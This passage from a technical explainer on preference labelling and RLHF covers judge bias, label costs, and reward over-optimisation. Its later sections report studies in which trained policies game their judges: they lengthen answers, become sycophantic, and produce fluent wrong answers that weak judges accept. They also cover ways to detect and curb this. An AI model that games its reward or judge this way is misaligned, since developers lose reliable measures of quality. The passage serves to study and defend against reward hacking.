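A still scores higher, as it would with any error rate below 50%, but the fitted gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. Collecting more labels makes up for the noise. If 60% of people prefer A, the same error rate lowers A's share of the labels to 56%, and the developer needs about 263 labels instead of 92 before the margin of error rules out a tie.

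Suppose a judge never misclicks but adds 2 points to the score of the warmer answer, C. A's lead of 1.39 over C becomes a deficit of 0.61, and A's share falls to 35%. More labels from this judge won't help, and *ABC-Align* (2026) argues that correcting such errors requires a source of truth outside the judge.

The rule of thumb describes large datasets fairly well, but each half has important exceptions. Biased instructions can badly bias human labels. This happened with the evasive answers in Anthropic's earlier data, and more labels under the same instructions would not have fixed them. People also favour some qualities more than models do. In the ResearchQA comparisons described earlier, length swayed people more than it swayed three of the model judges.

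Model labels can also be noisy, particularly when the judge is a small model. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 Large picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the extra-small model did so in 56%. If the developer randomises the order, these position-based choices add noise to the dataset.

Some of the apparent noise in human labels is real disagreement. Liu, Shi and Sun describe PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, which records who gave each preference so that researchers can study such differences. If 60% of users prefer just the answer "66" and 40% want to see the working, human labels will roughly reflect that split. A model judge that always picks the short answer produces more consistent data, but that data leaves out the preference of the other 40%.

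### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

If people label a random sample of the pairs that the judge has labelled, the developer can measure the judge's bias and subtract it:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all pairs − (judge's rate − people's rate on the shared pairs)

Suppose 50,000 pairs each contain a warm answer and a plain one, and the judge picks the warm answer in 62% of them. On 500 pairs that people also label, the judge picks the warm answer in 61% and people pick it in 45%. Subtracting this 16-point difference from 62% gives a corrected rate of 46%.

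The small sample limits how precise the correction can be. If the judge and the people agree on 80% of the shared pairs, the margin of error is 3.7 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone would have given an estimate of 45% with a margin of 4.4 points. Without the judge, the developer would need about 700 human labels to reach a margin of 3.7 points, so the judge's 50,000 labels save about 200 human ones.

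A judge that agrees more closely with people would save more human labels. But *ABC-Align* cites a 2025 proof that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method that removes the judge's bias can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, however many model labels are available. This limit matters most to frontier developers, who may have no better model than the one they are training.

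The same subtraction works on the loss in training. The developer calculates the average loss with the judge's labels on all the pairs, then subtracts the difference between the loss with the judge's labels and the loss with human labels on the pairs that have both. *ABC-Align* tested its own method of correcting biased labels on school mathematics with Llama 3.2 3B. The method beat the alternatives at every proportion of true labels, and its lead was largest when true labels were scarcest. The true labels recorded whether an answer was correct, which is less ambiguous than whether people like it.

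### Choosing which pairs people label

A random sample is needed to measure bias, but it spends many labels on pairs that the judge already gets right. Several methods instead pick the pairs for which a human label should be most useful. In the statistical theory that Liu, Shi and Sun describe, the information from one comparison depends on the predicted probability P that the first answer wins and on how much the answers differ. With a single feature, it is:

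information = P × (1 − P) × (difference between the answers)²

If the answers in two pairs differ by the same amount, a label on a pair with P = 0.5, where either answer is equally likely to be preferred, gives about five times as much information as a label on a pair with P = 0.95, where the result is nearly certain in advance. Two almost identical answers also have a P near 0.5, but a label on them gives the reward model little information.

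In *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Miranda, Wang and colleagues proposed learning which items should go to people and which to a model. Lambert cites the paper as part of the evidence for sending the hard cases to people.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model's labels for all the data. It trains a reward model on those labels and uses its scores for the training pairs to find labels that are probably wrong. People correct these, and the process repeats. *RLTHF* reports that this matches the quality of fully human-labelled data while saving most of the human work.

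The weak point of this approach is that the reward model learned from the same labels it has to check. Pairs where the judge occasionally picks $68 over $66 will look odd beside the rest, but if the judge picks the warmly worded wrong answer every time, the reward model learns to do the same and the check misses the error.

An invented example shows what is at stake. A judge has mislabelled 2,000 of 10,000 pairs, and the developer can pay people to label 1,000, which we can assume they do perfectly:

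| Use of the 1,000 human labels | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|
| Correct random pairs | 1,800 |
| Correct flagged pairs, half of which are wrong | 1,500 |
| Label random pairs, find one cause behind 60% of the errors, and fix it in the judge's prompt | 720 |

Correcting flagged pairs works better than correcting random ones, but fixing a systematic error in the judge is better than either, because the improved judge can relabel the other 9,000 pairs. This depends on the errors sharing a cause that a new prompt can remove. Prompts can fail to do this, as when the instruction to ignore length hardly changed the judges' verdicts. It therefore makes sense to label a random sample first to look for systematic errors, and then use flagged pairs to find the errors that remain.

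### Human labels as examples for the judge

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human labels to guide model labelling on a much larger scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. People took part only in the first stage, which had eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. Each round had four steps:

1. People labelled some pairs under a strict protocol.
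2. The researchers trained a reward model on model-made labels and tested it on the human-labelled pairs.
3. For each human-labelled pair, the system fetched similar pairs from the unlabelled pool. It fetched up to eight if the reward model had chosen the wrong answer and fewer if it had been right. A correct prediction with a probability of 0.6 brought in up to four pairs, and one with 0.9 brought in one.
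4. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

In the second stage, reward models from the first stage checked the remaining public pairs. Language models relabelled many of the pairs where a reward model disagreed with the existing label.

The researchers ran several versions of a single round to find out which parts mattered, and averaged the reward model's scores on a set of benchmarks. Adding pairs checked by language models raised the average by 0.1 points over the starting data, which could be chance, while adding pairs checked by people raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models human-labelled examples in their prompt raised the average by 0.9 points over model labels made without them, at little extra cost.

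The advantage of human labels depended heavily on how people worked. In a separate experiment, the same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs with different kinds of help:

| What the annotators had | Gain over the starting reward model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | +0.4 |
| Also model-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models as aids | +3.2 |

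The three sets could differ by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the gain from unaided people is too small to be sure of. Under the full protocol, annotators had to search the web to check facts and have a language model run code to check that it worked.

These labels also aren't purely human, because annotators could consult a language model as long as they didn't rely on it entirely. The MT-Bench study described earlier found that consulting a model can change people's minds. A developer who wants to use human labels to detect a judge's bias should at least prevent annotators from consulting that judge.

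Careful selection mattered more than the number of pairs. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve the starting reward model. About 290,000 pairs from an early version of the curated data were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. These comparisons use benchmark scores and didn't test policies trained with the reward models.

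### What the labels cost

Lee and colleagues put the price of one summary comparison in 2023 at $0.67 from a commercial human labelling service and $0.06 from GPT-4. The second figure covers two calls, one in each order, with about 830 tokens of input and 61 of reasoning. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and of setting up the judge. Lambert's newer estimates of $1 to $10 or more for a human label and under a cent for a model's make the gap much wider:

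| Labels | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 92,000 human labels | $92,000 to $920,000 or more |
| 92,000 model labels | under $920 |
| 92,000 model labels and 1,000 human ones | $1,000 to about $11,000 or more |

Human labels can make up most of the labeling cost even when people label only about 1% of the pairs, so they should be used where a model's labels aren't adequate.

For an ordinary chat assistant, a model can probably label nearly all the preference data, while people write the criteria and label a random sample to test the model. People can then take over any criterion on which the model fails. For a shop's chat assistant, a program might check the arithmetic and the model might compare answers for tone and conciseness. If the test shows that the model misjudges how to handle an angry customer, people might judge that instead.

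The case for human labels is stronger where mistakes do serious harm. Lee and colleagues advise treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, because a policy trained on a model judge's biased labels may amplify the bias. Expert comparisons may cost more than Lambert's range, since rating a single answer in the Rwandan study cost over $9.

A small team with no budget for human labelling can still label the 200 pairs for the pass-or-fail check itself.

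### What developers disclose

Developers of open models publish the most about their labels. The Olmo 3 team named the judge and the models that generated its strong-weak pairs, and reported how many prompts it used. The Skywork team described its annotation protocol and how it combined human and model labels.

Much less is public about the leading commercial models. Lambert says that frontier developers still use human preference data and treat it as a competitive advantage, though he thinks some of that advantage may come from their users' prompts and implicit feedback. He doesn't say what proportion of the labels at any of these companies come from humans. He says Anthropic still uses a constitution but has changed its methods substantially since 2022, so the numbers in the Constitutional AI paper don't show how it trains Claude today.

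## What happens when a model learns to please its judge

A judge or reward model is only a proxy for the quality a developer wants, whether its labels come from people or from a model. Training favours whatever raises the proxy's score, including answers that the proxy overrates. Over-optimisation means raising that score so far that real quality levels off or falls.

Suppose a judge of the shirt answers rewards both accuracy and warmth. Early in training, the policy stops giving answers such as $88, which raises both the judge's score and the real quality. Once the policy gets most sums right, warmer wording is the easiest way to raise the score further. If the judge sometimes scores a warm answer with the wrong amount above a correct one, further training can make answers like C more common while the judge's score keeps rising.

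### The gold reward model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, who would have cost too much to use at every stage. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

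The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. Two simple curves fitted the gold score, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

α sets how quickly the gain builds up, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. Larger proxies had a smaller β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve gives:

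| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence from the starting policy to achieve the same gain, so the KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

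Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. In the normal model used earlier for best-of-n, a judge with a correlation of 0.6 makes the gain smaller, but more selection never lowers quality.

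The gold model is also only a stand-in for people, and the experiment leaves out any gap between people's labels and what they really want. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for models that can actively manipulate the reward model.

### Later tests of the curves

The original experiment found that more comparisons helped, but it didn't find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain was roughly proportional to:

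√(the smaller of ln M and K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It implies that if K isn't the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the gain by only about 12%. It also implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

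DPO also over-optimises, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

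### How it shows in the answers

Longer answers are the most familiar sign. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with a judge that checked each answer against a rubric. They then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's. With the rubric in front of them, these three judges preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed as follows:

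| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The policy could therefore score higher by adding material, and its answers came to contain more claims, including more false ones.

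Flattery and a confident tone can become more common in the same way. Reward models can learn to score sycophantic phrasing highly, and policies then exploit this, according to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Sycophancy can also come from preference pairs that look neutral, as with Olmo 3's data.

A policy that finds a high-scoring pattern repeats it, so its outputs tend to become less varied. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories. In one case, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage began with the same line, a problem that a reader who saw only one story wouldn't notice.

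The clearest warning is a judge's score that climbs while blind human ratings stay flat. Recent experiments mostly replace the people with stronger models, which leaves some doubt about the result. Mathematics avoids this doubt because the answers are known. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on school problems with judges that didn't see the correct answers. These are the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy after 150 training steps:

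| Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The wrong answers were often fluent. In one that the 7B judge accepted, every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

The judge may not have caused the flat accuracy in the last row, since rewarding this policy for correct answers didn't clearly raise its accuracy either. For a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 5.4 points, but none of the judges produced a clear gain.

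### Why the training judge can't reveal the problem

A developer who measures progress with the judge that supplied the labels or rewards counts its mistakes as successes. The judge's acceptance rate has two parts:

acceptance = accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted

Suppose the 3B judge in the table accepts 90% of right answers both before and after training, while the share of wrong answers it accepts rises from 40% to 91%. Its overall acceptance rate would then rise from 57% to 91%, which looks like a large improvement even though the policy gives fewer right answers.

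Holding back some prompts from training doesn't help, because the policy can use the same habits on new prompts. The 57% and 91% come from problems the policy never trained on. Switching to a judge from the same family may not help much either, because of preference leakage.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) proposes subtracting accuracy, measured against hidden correct answers, from the judge's acceptance rate. For the 3B judge, this gap grows from 24 to 66 points. Poems and advice have no correct answer to check against, so the developer needs ratings from people or at least from a different judge.

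### Whether stronger judges solve it

Stronger judges usually reduce over-optimisation. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At each stage of training, they measured the share of rubric items newly credited by the judge that all three reference models rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% without rising.

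Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of an item, gave credit for things the answer never stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

Using a strong judge also didn't make up for the rubric's flaws. The ratings in the table above come from training with GPT-OSS-120B, which applied the criteria fairly well, yet answers still got worse overall. The decline in medicine was about half as large as with GPT-4o-mini, and it was smaller still in science.

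Wang's results suggest that larger judges take longer to fool and are fooled less often. Within a model family, larger judges accepted fewer additional wrong answers after a model was trained against them, and the 7B Qwen judge took longer to fool than the smaller ones. But size isn't a reliable guide across families. Judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families came to accept between 37% and 85% of the wrong answers they had initially rejected. Most runs lasted only 150 to 250 steps, so they can't show whether longer training would have fooled the best judges more often.

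The evidence on reasoning judges conflicts. Raychev and colleagues trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the choices of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size. But when the judges were used to train policies, those that answered immediately produced the better peak result in seven of eight comparisons, by an average of 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67% on the usual Elo scale. More training could also make a reasoning judge more accurate but less useful. A judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

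The gold judge in this experiment also answered immediately, so it may share preferences with the judges that did the same. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the immediate-answer side in 42, which is too close to half to confirm or rule this out. Larger judges did help, even when they were bigger than the policy.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports the opposite result on general prompts. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges soon began to score worse with the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, while those trained with reasoning judges scored very well. However, trained policies had learned to give empty answers that judges reward, including judges not used in training, so the good scores don't show that reasoning judges solved the problem.

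A difference in training may explain part of the conflict. The reasoning judges in the second experiment learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, which the researchers found to be essential. Raychev and colleagues rewarded their judges only for the right verdict, so the reasoning behind it could have been unsound.

### Catching the decline

A separate evaluation judge can reveal over-optimisation that the training judge misses. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the policy every 20 steps. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Sonnet fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

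If one judge is simply stricter, the gap between the two scores stays constant, so only changes in the gap matter. Sonnet cost 20 times as much per token, so the researchers used it only for occasional checks. The main limit is that the second judge can share the first's weaknesses or have its own, as the good scores from gpt-oss-120b showed.

A held-out set of human-labelled comparisons protects against errors that models share. The prompts can stay the same, but people have to compare new answers from each version of the policy. With 200 comparisons, a 60% win rate has a margin of error of 6.8 points, so a gradual decline could go unnoticed.

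The set also must not be used for any tuning. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small set used to tune its prompt, but only 51.9% of the time on the full test suite.

Early stopping means keeping the policy from before the decline. In the medical experiment, that would have meant using the policy from about step 240 instead of step 600. But no fixed number of steps is safe. Raychev and colleagues found that, with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130.

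Mahmoud and colleagues offer a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers, and measure how likely the policy is to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with the rubric

The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write as if it had been given the rubric. In four training runs, the gap correlated with the reference models' scores at 0.91 or higher and peaked within 100 steps of them. It works as a signal only with rubrics, and it can't detect what the rubric leaves out. The researchers ran each setting only once.

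### Changing the training

A stronger KL penalty may help no more than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It only made training settle earlier, though they warned that this could depend on their settings. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, weakening the penalty from β = 0.1 to β = 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 Elo points. The policy with the stronger penalty had hardly moved from its starting point, so it had little chance to improve.

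Fresh labels on the current policy's answers should help a reward model that has gone stale. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add this much to the gold gain:

β × d × ln k

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single run peaks at a gain of 1.36, and four rounds over the same total distance, each with a new reward model, would give 3.24. They didn't test this. The calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first, and it must break down when the rounds become very short.

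Besides fresh answers from the policy, the developer needs new human labels, or a better judge, to correct the errors that the policy has begun to exploit. Raychev and colleagues' judges compared new answers from the current policy throughout training, but policies trained with reasoning judges still lost an average of 130 Elo points between their peak and the end of training, and those trained with the other judges lost 60.

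Ensembles combine several reward models or judges, so an answer has to satisfy more than one of them. Aouad et al. cite Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. as evidence that ensembles can reduce over-optimisation. Suppose three judges each accept 20% of bad answers of a certain kind. If their errors are independent, all three accept only 0.8% of them, but if they all accept the same bad answers, the figure stays at 20%. Requiring all three to agree also rejects more good answers. If each judge independently accepts 90% of good answers, only 73% pass.

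Developers can revise the rubric during training as the model picks up new habits. If answers to the shirt question start to include three paragraphs of shopping tips, the developer can add an item that penalises them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists changing rubrics among the methods that can help, citing 2025 work by Rezaei and colleagues. But a person or a model has to notice each new habit first. Mahmoud and colleagues list updating rubrics during training as a next step for their own experiments.

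Yang, Guo and colleagues tested an easier change that keeps the rubric's wording. At each training step, they ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, using the same selection for every answer to a prompt. This keeps a policy from relying on any one criterion always counting towards its score. Dropping half the criteria raised Sonnet's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

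The scores still fell from their peaks, but by less. Without this change, the policy peaked at 31.2% in medicine and 67.5% in science, so stopping that run at the right time would have given better results than training to the end with random criteria. Knowing when to stop requires an evaluation judge or human ratings that are independent of the reward.
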